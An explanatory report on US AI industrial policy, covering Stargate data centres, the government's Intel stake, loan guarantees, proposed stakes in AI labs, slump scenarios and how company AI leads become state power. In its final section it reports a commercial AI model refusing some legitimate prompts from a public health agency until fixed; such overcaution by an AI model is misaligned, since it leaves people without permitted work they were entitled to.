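Diplomacy brought OpenAI both a foreign site and foreign money. The Abu Dhabi campus is part of an agreement between the US and UAE governments, and both presidents attended its unveiling (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). According to The Straits Times, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Cutting those ties helps Washington in its rivalry with Beijing, and the investment helps OpenAI and its partners pay for their data centres. The US government therefore used its power over exports partly to raise capital for private companies.

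Most of this help, including the permit order and the tariff exemption, also applies to other companies' data centres. Those companies also describe their plans in national terms. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in November 2025, it presented them as a contribution to the government's AI Action Plan. Cleanview finds that OpenAI's sites are taking longer and costing more than its competitors', which suggests that the White House event gave OpenAI little practical advantage.

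Calling a data centre a national project does not bind local governments. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and Texas, where Trump's announcement placed the first Stargate site, has a moratorium on new approvals, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. After candidates who favour restrictions won seats in the November 2026 elections, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity plans for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

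### What the country gets

The best argument for Stargate is that the United States gets a very large amount of compute without the government paying for it. Apollo cost roughly $300 billion in today's money, and the companies are promising more than that for chips that will be out of date within a few years. Congress seems unlikely to approve such a sum every few years. Private investors also carry the risk of choosing the wrong site or technology, and a company that changes its mind can hand a site to another, as OpenAI did in Abilene.

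The government can benefit from the computers without owning them. As long as they are in Ohio or Texas, it can tax them, inspect them, control who uses them from abroad and, in an emergency, probably take priority over other customers. If American labs didn't build data centres at home, they would build more in places like Abu Dhabi, where Washington would have less control and Iran could attack them more easily. This argument holds even if OpenAI doesn't care about the national interest, but it applies equally to data centres that Google or Microsoft builds without presenting them as national projects.

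SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion gas plant for the Ohio campus with Japanese money, and Baxtel reports that the US government will own it. The money appears to be part of the investment that Japan promised in 2025 in return for lower American tariffs. If so, the government will get a power station through its trade policy, and the station's main customer will be a private data centre.

The objection to presenting these data centres as national projects is that the public bears many of the burdens near the sites while private companies keep control. A data centre needs land, roads and huge amounts of electricity, and nearby residents have to live with the construction and any gas plants that power it. In a Gallup survey of March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment,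 up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) includes both figures.

OpenAI has responded with promises. In Ohio, it says that SB Energy will pay for the new power lines and grid upgrades, that the cooling system will recirculate its water, and that the two companies will give the community $80 million, almost $3,000 for each of Pike County's roughly 27,000 residents. The project should create 2,500 permanent jobs, which is many for a small county but few for a project that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Days after the elections, OpenAI announced a wider compact with communities that host its data centres, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*.

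These promises address part of the objection. If SB Energy pays for the power lines, other customers will not have to. But their electricity could still become more expensive if the campus adds demand faster than new power plants add supply. This could happen early on, because the first 800 megawatts will largely use the local utility's existing infrastructure, and the new gas plants come later. Host communities also depend on OpenAI to keep its word, though it has promised to publish yearly reports on hiring, water and energy use.

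The compact does not address control, which matters to all taxpayers because federal land and diplomacy belong to the whole country. The government could ask for something specific in return. In the nineteenth century Congress gave American railway companies large areas of public land, and for decades afterwards they had to carry federal troops and freight at reduced rates. A similar bargain in Ohio might reserve some of the computers for university researchers or public agencies, or let the government buy time on them at cost. OpenAI's announcement lists grants, jobs, taxes and student credits, but neither of these.

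## Government shares, loan guarantees and rescue promises

Private owners and lenders carry most of Stargate's risk and would keep most of its profit. A government can change that split without building anything itself by taking shares in a company, guaranteeing its loans or agreeing to buy its products.

| Instrument | What the state gives | What the state gets | Likely effect on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
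| Shares | Cash, or grants it had already promised | Part of the company's value, sometimes votes | Less need to borrow, more attention to officials |
| Warrant (a right to buy shares later at a fixed price) | Usually other help, such as a loan | A gain if the share price rises | Small, unless the warrant depends on what the company does |
| Special or "golden" share | An approval, or a token sum | A veto or a board seat | It must consult officials on some decisions |
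| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders | Sometimes a fee or warrants | It borrows more cheaply and can take bigger risks |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy, often at a set price | The product | It builds capacity sooner |
| Expected rescue | Nothing on paper | Nothing | Much like a guarantee, but without a fee |

### The Intel stake

Intel is the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the United States. The Biden administration had awarded it billions of dollars in grants for new factories, and in August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged the unpaid part for shares. Intel announced on 22 August that the government would acquire 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion price came from grants Intel had already won, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military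 chips.

The government's stake in Intel came with no board seat and no right to inside information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. It also gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or to share in the resulting profits, and dropped most of the construction milestones that Intel had to meet before each payment. Washington therefore lost some of its say over what Intel builds.

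Howard Lutnick justified the exchange by saying "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025). Trump also hoped that making more chips in the United States would help the country keep its lead over China in AI (Fortune, 2025).

Intel's board had little enthusiasm for the deal. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit, which WIRED reported. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month, according to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer acknowledged that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. In its minutes, the board called the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

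The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Even if Intel wins, the notes are good evidence that officials used the government's other powers to get the shares.

The government's Intel stake has been a good investment so far, on paper. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values it at about $61 billion at its peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, still nearly three times the grants. Trump told Fortune in May that he "should have asked for more" and could sell the shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026).

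The deal also gave the government a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it may use only if Intel's stake in its chip factories falls below 51%. At early November's price of about $55, using the warrant would transfer roughly $8 billion from Intel's other shareholders to the government. The warrant therefore penalizes Intel for selling control of the factories, and the penalty grows as its share price rises. Of all the deal's terms, this one does the most to align Intel's choices with the government's aim of making chips in America.

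### Loan guarantees

Suppose a bank lends an AI company $10 billion to build a data centre, and the government promises to cover the bank's losses. If the company defaults, selling the data centre would recover half the loan, and the government would pay the other $5 billion. With a 20% chance of default, the guarantee's expected cost to the government is $1 billion.

A loan guarantee has an expected cost, but officials may treat it as free because the government pays nothing when it signs and will most likely never have to pay. Since 1990, American budget law has tried to prevent this by requiring federal agencies to record the expected cost at the start.

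The company gains about as much as the state gives up. Assume the loan lasts a year and a safe loan would cost 4%. Without the guarantee, the bank must charge 17.5% to earn 4% on average, because there is a one-in-five chance that it gets back only half the loan. With the guarantee, it can charge 4%, which saves the company $1.35 billion if the company repays the loan. The government could charge a fee of about $1 billion to cover its expected cost, but that would remove most of the company's gain.

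If the government guaranteed ten such loans, the expected cost would be $10 billion. Usually only a few of the borrowers would fail, but AI companies share customers, suppliers and investors, so all ten could fail together and leave the government owing $50 billion at once.

Guarantees also encourage gambling. The company might, for example, have a choice between putting the $10 billion into a cautious project that returns $11 billion for certain and a gamble that is equally likely to return $14 billion or $4 billion. Leaving interest aside, the cautious project earns its owners $1 billion. The gamble earns them $4 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2 billion, because the government covers the shortfall. A bank would refuse to fund the gamble without a guarantee, since it returns only $9 billion on average, less than it costs. If the government covered only 80% of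 the loss, the bank would still have a reason to check what the company was doing.

The American government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lost nearly all of the money after the company went bankrupt in 2011. At about the same time, it lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan ahead of schedule in 2013. The government held warrants for about three million Tesla shares, but they lapsed because of the early repayment, so it got its money back with interest but did not gain from the later rise in Tesla's share price.

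The US government did better with Chrysler. In 1980 it guaranteed $1.2 billion of the carmaker's loans in return for warrants, which it sold for $311 million after Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983. Such warrants give taxpayers part of the gains in return for covering possible losses.

### Purchase commitments

A company may hesitate to build a factory if it is unsure anyone will buy the output, and a government can remove that doubt by promising to buy it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department made such a promise to MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. It guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and a buyer for the magnets from a new factory. It also bought $400 million of preferred shares, according to Fortune.

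Some months after OpenAI asked the White House for loan guarantees, Sam Altman suggested that governments might buy large amounts of computing power and decide how to use it. Such a purchase would give the public something specific, which OpenAI's arrangements in Ohio do not.

The danger of promising to buy computing at a fixed price is that the market price may fall. If it fell 20% each year, the government would be paying about three times the market rate after five years. The company would also have less reason to cut its costs, because its largest customer could not leave.

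### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against the same equipment. A few hours later she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

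David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he treated as a separate matter.

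Chip factories are separate in that other companies would own them and the country has few of them. But OpenAI would be a large customer, so cheaper financing for the factories could still lower its costs.

Sacks's refusal matters because a government can create a backstop without a formal guarantee. Investors treated the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as safe for decades, although the government insisted that it did not guarantee their debts, so both could borrow more cheaply than ordinary companies. In 2008 the government rescued them, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. The companies have since paid the Treasury more than that in dividends, but officials could not have counted on that at the time.

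If lenders expected the state to rescue OpenAI, the company would get some of the benefit of a guarantee without paying for one, and the state would carry the risk without recording any cost. Describing data centres as vital to national security encourages this expectation, whatever the companies intend. Sacks's argument is good against rescuing a single lab, since its American rivals could hire its staff and buy its chips, but it is weaker in a slump that threatens several labs at once.

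### The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI labs

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to households. In early June the public learned that OpenAI and the White House had been discussing a more direct arrangement for over a year. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government.

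Trump confirmed the discussions on 5 June and said that the American public could become "a partner with the companies". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible candidates, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The same day, he summed up his approach to Intel as "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10% of the company", according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on government equity stakes* (2026).

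Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed earlier that week that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics, but their proposals would give the government very different levels of control. A 5% shareholder shares in the gains but can easily be outvoted, while a shareholder with half the votes could block almost any decision that needs shareholders' approval. A 50% stake might not give the government that power at Anthropic, where the founders control a narrow majority of ordinary votes, unless Congress overrode the arrangement.

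In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values this at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. It could also extend to other AI developers, and a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion.

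A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the frontier labs. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By early December the government had not taken a stake in any frontier lab.

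Selling 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation would raise only enough for the government to pay each of America's roughly 130 million households about $330, once. The federal government already has a larger claim on the labs' future profits through tax than a 5% stake would give it. It takes 21% of a company's taxable profit and shareholders own the remaining 79%, so a 5% stake would add a claim on about 4% of profit before tax. Sanders's 50% would add about 40%. One advantage of shares over tax is that a government can sell them before the company makes any profit.

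### State shareholding in China

China's internet regulator uses tiny shareholdings to gain a say inside companies. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund the regulator helped set up, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns its licences for news and video in China and does not affect its business abroad. In 2023 another state-backed company bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary.

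The Intel deal is almost the reverse of the Chinese shares, since the American government has billions of dollars at stake and hardly any formal control. The closest American equivalent is the golden share that U.S. Steel gave the government to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. Deutscher notes that this share lets officials veto plant closures and some other decisions.

Chinese state funds invest far more, generally to promote industrial growth. Besides the Big Fund, which holds stakes in chipmakers, China has had a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) since January 2025. In 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also put money into Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. Cities usually want offices, jobs and tax revenue in return, so they compete with one another for the same companies. Treating all these holdings as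 one national investment would therefore be misleading.

State ownership is also a poor guide to which Chinese labs lead. DeepSeek built R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund.

### When a regulator owns part of a company

Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers should share in the gains from an industry that the government helps with grants, land and diplomacy. They also expect shares to improve security and give the government leverage.

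Sharing the gains is the best of these reasons for governments to take shares in companies. Under the Intel grants alone, taxpayers would have received only some profit-sharing if Intel's shares had risen. The government's stake is now worth far more than the grants.

The security argument for government shares depends on their terms. The US government's warrant for Intel shares discourages the company from selling its factories, but a passive 5% stake in OpenAI would not stop that company from moving staff or computers abroad. The government already has export controls and can block foreign takeovers.

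Officials got the government's shares in Intel by using leverage they already had over the company. In November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang and afterwards said that it "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). The company said that it had relied on input from senior officials in judging that his return posed no national security risk, according to *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Trump could influence Nvidia without a shareholder's vote because of his office, his friendship with Huang and the government's control of export licences.

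Despite these benefits, owning shares can give the government a conflict of interest, and the shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 shows how this could work. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic, an order to take the models offline would have threatened the value of its $48 billion holding. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, it would have stood to gain, since OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose that month. Officials might have had good reasons to make the same decision in both cases, but Anthropic and its customers would have had cause to doubt those reasons.

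Owning shares in one AI company gives a government a reason to favour it over its rivals. A government that collects 21% of profits can also lose revenue when it restrains a company, but the tax applies to OpenAI and Anthropic alike, so it gives officials no reason to prefer one. A share price is also public every day, and a politician can claim credit when it rises. Trump asked Fortune, "Do I get credit for it?" when discussing the rise in Intel's shares.

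The Intel deal already raises a version of this problem. The Commerce Department's lawyer advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side with customers, and many potential customers need export licences from the same department. Calcalist reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel within weeks of the deal, and that Trump then celebrated the rise in the government's stake. Huang said that the administration played no part in the investment. He may well be right, but owning Intel shares makes it harder for the government to show that such deals are purely commercial.

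If the government took the same percentage of every large lab, it would have no financial reason to favour one of them. It would still have an interest in the value of the whole group, which price cuts, new entrants and strict safety rules could all reduce. An antitrust official who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to compete harder on price would be working against the Treasury's investment. Placing non-voting shares in a fund with no role in regulation would reduce this conflict, though the president could still watch the share price. If the aim is only to share the gains, a higher tax on very large AI profits would create less of a conflict, but it would raise nothing until companies made those profits.

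The conflict is different in China. The regulator's 1% stake in a subsidiary is worth too little to make it lenient, but having a director inside the company lets it influence decisions before outsiders know about them.

### Whether a stake makes the company's race the state's race

Owning shares in an AI company or guaranteeing its loans gives officials a financial reason to care about the commercial race, because the state gains from its shares when the company does well and loses money on its guarantee when the company fails. But much of what makes an AI company valuable adds nothing to its country's power over other countries. If OpenAI took $10 billion of business from Anthropic, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would gain, even though the United States would have the same customers, chips and engineers.

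If the American government held shares in all the American labs, its interests would be closer to theirs, because it would gain when they won business from Chinese rivals. It would also gain when they raised prices for American customers. The government would still need a contract or a legal order before the armed forces could use the labs' models. A state can also make a company serve its purposes without owning a stake, as Beijing did when it forced the reversal of Manus's sale to Meta.

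Whether a government's financial stake in a company serves its national goals therefore depends on the conditions attached. The Intel warrant penalizes the company for a specific act that officials think would weaken the country, but the government gains on its ordinary shares whenever Intel's share price rises, whatever the reason. Suppose OpenAI moved its best researchers to Abu Dhabi and its shares rose because costs were lower there. A government with a 5% stake and no conditions would make money from the move while losing some of the capability it wanted to keep at home.

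## What an AI investment slump would do to the two countries' positions

A government with shares in AI labs would lose money if investors turned against the industry. A country might also lose engineers, companies and future compute, whether or not its government owned shares. How much each country would lose depends on where its AI funding comes from and who ends up with the chips and staff.

### Who pays for AI in each country

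American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP, according to the economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud services, do most of the buying. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend over $740 billion this year, according to Сизов's *У гурті інвесторів у штучний інтелект з'явилися сумніви у вартості інфраструктури* (2026).

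*The economics of the AI boom* estimates that the share of data-centre spending these companies pay for from their own cash has fallen from about 100% to about 60% in three years. Alphabet's investment exceeded the cash from its business by $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's did by $42.4 billion over twelve months.

Lenders and outside investors supply part of the money for the AI buildout. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection that debt would cover about 40% of the $2.9 trillion of computing that hyperscalers need between 2025 and 2028. Some $800 billion of that debt would come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies.

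Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint company borrowed $27 billion towards the total cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site on four-year leases and may leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta pays the difference. The debt stays off Meta's books, but Meta still carries much of the risk.

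The neoclouds are weaker borrowers. These young companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave has $41.6 billion of corporate debt (Sirois 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). Neoclouds also depend on a few large customers. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, another neocloud (Gibson 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). If Anthropic could not pay, both companies and their lenders would be in trouble.

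Chinese companies spend much less than American ones, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming". China's funding comes from state chip and AI funds, city governments, and large companies such as Alibaba, which in February 2025 promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China's narrower investments as partly an attempt to avoid a bubble. Caixin Global (2026) instead warns that China invests too little, and blames export controls, cautious capital markets, cheap labour and the property slump.

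China is only partly insulated, though. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, and many Chinese manufacturers sell parts to American data centres. Shares in Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, fell 12.3% on 16 November 2026, according to 阿尔法工场's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026).

### What the boom adds to American GDP

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumes that 75% of the extra investment went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

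If both reversed, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", though he stresses that it is only one model. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

A model of this kind is better at tracing a fall in spending than a chain of defaults. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it premature to say that AI debt threatens the whole financial system. However, almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey named hyperscalers' spending as the likeliest source of a panic in the debt market, according to CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

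### How a slump would unfold

The main index of American chip shares fell 12.2% on 5 November 2026. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared new limits on data centres. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record, and UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

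Share prices had fallen, but investment had not yet slumped. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue about 20% above the $96.2 billion it had announced in August (NVIDIA, 2026), and it expected further growth.

In a slump, funding would stop first for companies that need new loans every year. Neoclouds would cancel chip orders and leave buildings half finished. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers might then move work out of rented data centres into their own, which would cut the neoclouds' income further.

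Weaker labs would fail or merge next. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough revenue that they could raise prices or cut research, but a lab with few customers would have to find a buyer. If an American lab sold itself to another American company, the industry would lose a competitor, but the United States would keep most of the staff and chips. In China, Alibaba and Tencent would be natural buyers for the smaller labs.

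**Chips and data centres would become cheap** as lenders sold what they had seized from borrowers that defaulted. This would help surviving labs, universities and new companies, but it would hurt Nvidia, whose new chips would compete with used ones. Chinese companies would want the used chips too. American licensing rules would block most open sales, but a desperate seller might check less carefully where its chips were going.

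Staff would move, mostly to other employers in the same country. The United States would be at greater risk of losing foreign engineers. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, so a Chinese lab could recruit people who had never intended to go home.

Companies would ask governments to lend to them, buy from them or rescue them. American labs would also look for more defence work, as Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts.

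### How fast the lead in compute would shrink

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and adds 100 a year, while China has 10 and adds 10. After a year the totals are 200 and 20, so the ratio is still 10 to 1. If the United States adds only 50 while China still adds 10, the totals are 150 and 20, and the ratio falls to 7.5 to 1.

The American lead would shrink slowly because the existing chips would still be there. If the compute that labs use doubles every six months, as in the rough conversion used earlier for chip sales, a fall in the American compute advantage from tenfold to 7.5-fold would cut the lead from about 20 months to a little over 17. A slump would disturb that doubling, so these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

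The table extends the example to three years. In two rows, chips also lose a third of their usefulness each year as better ones appear.

| Case | Ratio after one year | Ratio after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both continue as before | 10 | 10 |
| US halves its additions | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| US halves its additions, chips lose a third of their usefulness a year | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| US stops adding | 5.0 | 2.5 |
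| US stops adding, chips lose a third of their usefulness a year | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Both halve their additions | 10 | 10 |

How long the slump lasts matters more than how sharply it starts. If the United States keeps adding five times as much as China, the ratio of the American total to the Chinese total drifts towards 5 but never falls below it. If American companies stop buying altogether, most of the lead disappears in three years. A slump that hits both countries equally leaves the ratio unchanged.

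National totals also don't show who uses the chips. If three American labs merged, the new lab could train a larger model than any of them could before, even if the country had bought fewer chips.

### The telecom crash of 2000 to 2002

American companies invested about 0.8% of GDP a year in telecom networks between 1996 and 2003, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. They borrowed heavily on the basis of internet traffic forecasts that proved far too high. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fibre-optic cable went unused for years.

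The cables outlasted the companies that had laid them. Fortune's *Pivot to debt* points out that later owners took over the networks and customers got cheaper bandwidth. Video streaming and cloud computing grew by using this capacity, and American companies led in both. Investors lost a lot of money, but the United States kept its strong position in the internet industry.

In 2002 Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia, owned by Singapore's state investment company, agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific. Hutchison withdrew after American security officials objected to its involvement. ST Telemedia completed the purchase alone in 2003, after accepting security conditions on the network. Level 3, an American company, bought Global Crossing in 2011.

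The loss of equipment makers lasted longer. Lucent, the American company that had inherited Bell Labs, lent its customers money to buy its products. When those customers failed, it lost both the loans and the orders. Its annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to $8.5 billion in 2003, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Its Canadian rival Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

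Nvidia is taking a risk similar to Lucent's with its reported guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, but the guarantee could cost it almost a full quarter's revenue.

The telecom crash explains only part of how China's Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment in 2012. The crash weakened Lucent and Nortel, but Huawei also overtook Ericsson, which had survived it. The crash hurt Huawei too. Its sales fell in 2002, and its founder reportedly came close to selling its hardware business to Motorola in 2003. Huawei recovered by selling at low prices, often in poorer countries, and a Chinese state bank lent money to its customers. It later hired Nortel engineers, including Wen Tong, who went on to lead its 5G research.

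AI assets differ most clearly from fibre in how long they last. Fibre laid in 1999 can still carry traffic, and replacing the equipment at each end increases its capacity. Newer AI chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing hardware. Only the remaining third, spent on buildings and power connections, could sit unused until customers came, as the fibre did, and even those might need costly refitting for newer chips.

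Demand is also stronger today. The fibre lay unused because few people needed it, whereas Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that companies renting out AI chips say they have customers lined up for years. Some of those customers pay with investors' money, however, so part of that demand would disappear in a slump.

### Three forecasts

An AI investment slump could strengthen China's position. Chatham House expects that American companies would cut staff, raise prices and focus on wealthy customers and defence contracts. Chinese companies would then sell cheap AI to developing countries, which would find it harder to switch as they built it into more of their infrastructure. Huawei's history makes this plausible. Chatham House's argument relied partly on a claim that language models were reaching a plateau. The models of 2026 have disproved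 that claim, but too much debt could still cause a slump while models improve.

The main weakness of this forecast is that Chinese companies are short of chips, and a slump in America would not help Huawei make more. Chinese labs that learn from American models through distillation would also have fewer new ones to learn from. A country that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers depends less on China than one that bought a Huawei phone network.

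**One forecast is that little would change.** The existing chips, data centres and engineers would mostly stay where they are, and stronger companies would take over from weaker ones. The American armed forces would also keep their AI. The Week (2026) argues that the links between AI research and defence procurement developed over a decade and do not depend on quarterly earnings. A strategist quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) thinks a mild slowdown could even help, because limits on spending now would make the boom last longer. This forecast is convincing for a slump of a year or so, but much less so for three years without new chips, as the table shows.

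If private money disappeared while both governments still believed that AI would decide the balance of power, they might pay for frontier models themselves. A Chatham House study argues that defence demand, worries about sovereignty and fears of a bubble could together bring governments further into the race and open it to more competitors. The US government already owns part of Intel, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds.

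Replacing half of today's American AI spending would cost the government about $420 billion a year, more than the whole Apollo programme cost in today's money, so it would more likely pay for one or two labs and the compute they need. That would preserve a national capability but not the present industry. China has less spending to replace and already has funds that buy shares in AI companies, so the state could take over gradually there.

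| Forecast | Early signs |
| --- | --- |
| China gains | American chip purchases fall much faster than Chinese ones; Chinese models take a larger share of customers' spending, not just of tokens; foreign engineers leave America |
| Little changes | Hyperscalers keep building; American companies buy failed neoclouds and labs; seized chips quickly find new users; Chinese AI investment falls too |
| The state takes over | Labs earn a growing share of revenue from governments; officials offer emergency loans and decide in return who may use the models |

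Token counts and share prices are the least useful signs of a slump because they move quickly and often reverse. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the SOX chip index fell 12.2% in November, was back above 10,000 points on 3 December, and fell 6.4% the next day. Hyperscalers' spending plans are more informative because they determine how many chips arrive a year or two later. Three large cloud companies spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet still expects its spending to rise in 2027.

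## How far a company's lead becomes state power

Companies own a country's AI models and most of its AI chips, and they employ most of its AI engineers. These resources add to the government's power only through conversion, the steps that turn a company's commercial strength into something the state can use.

### The steps of conversion

| Step | What the state needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
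| Access | A contract or a legal order | The company refuses the terms, or officials fall out with it |
| Adaptation | A version of the model that suits official work | The model refuses legitimate requests |
| Secure deployment | Vetted suppliers and protected computers | Vetting takes too long, or spies steal the model |
| Training | Staff who know when to rely on the model and when to check it | Staff ignore the model or trust it too much |
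| Effect | A result that rival states cannot match or block | Rivals have a similar model or a good defence |

Anthropic's work for the American government shows how long it can take for a company's lead to become state power. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had trouble adapting Claude to its work. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Intelligence and defence agencies have had a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025.

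Eighteen months of conversion is far longer than the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier. But a country loses its lead to slow conversion only if its rival converts faster. Suppose one country's labs are *L* months ahead, its armed forces need *a* months to put a new model to use, and the rival's forces need *b* months. The leading country's forces then have the advantage for *L* + *b* − *a* months. With a four-month lead and 18 months of conversion on both sides, the advantage is still four months. If the rival needs only ten months, its forces get the capability four months earlier, even though its labs are behind. By this arithmetic, speeding up official adoption by six months helps a government as much as extending its labs' lead by six months.

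The government has to vet a supplier only once, so it can adopt that supplier's later models much faster. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was already using Mythos 5 when Anthropic took it offline three days after release, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

### A decisive lead or wide adoption

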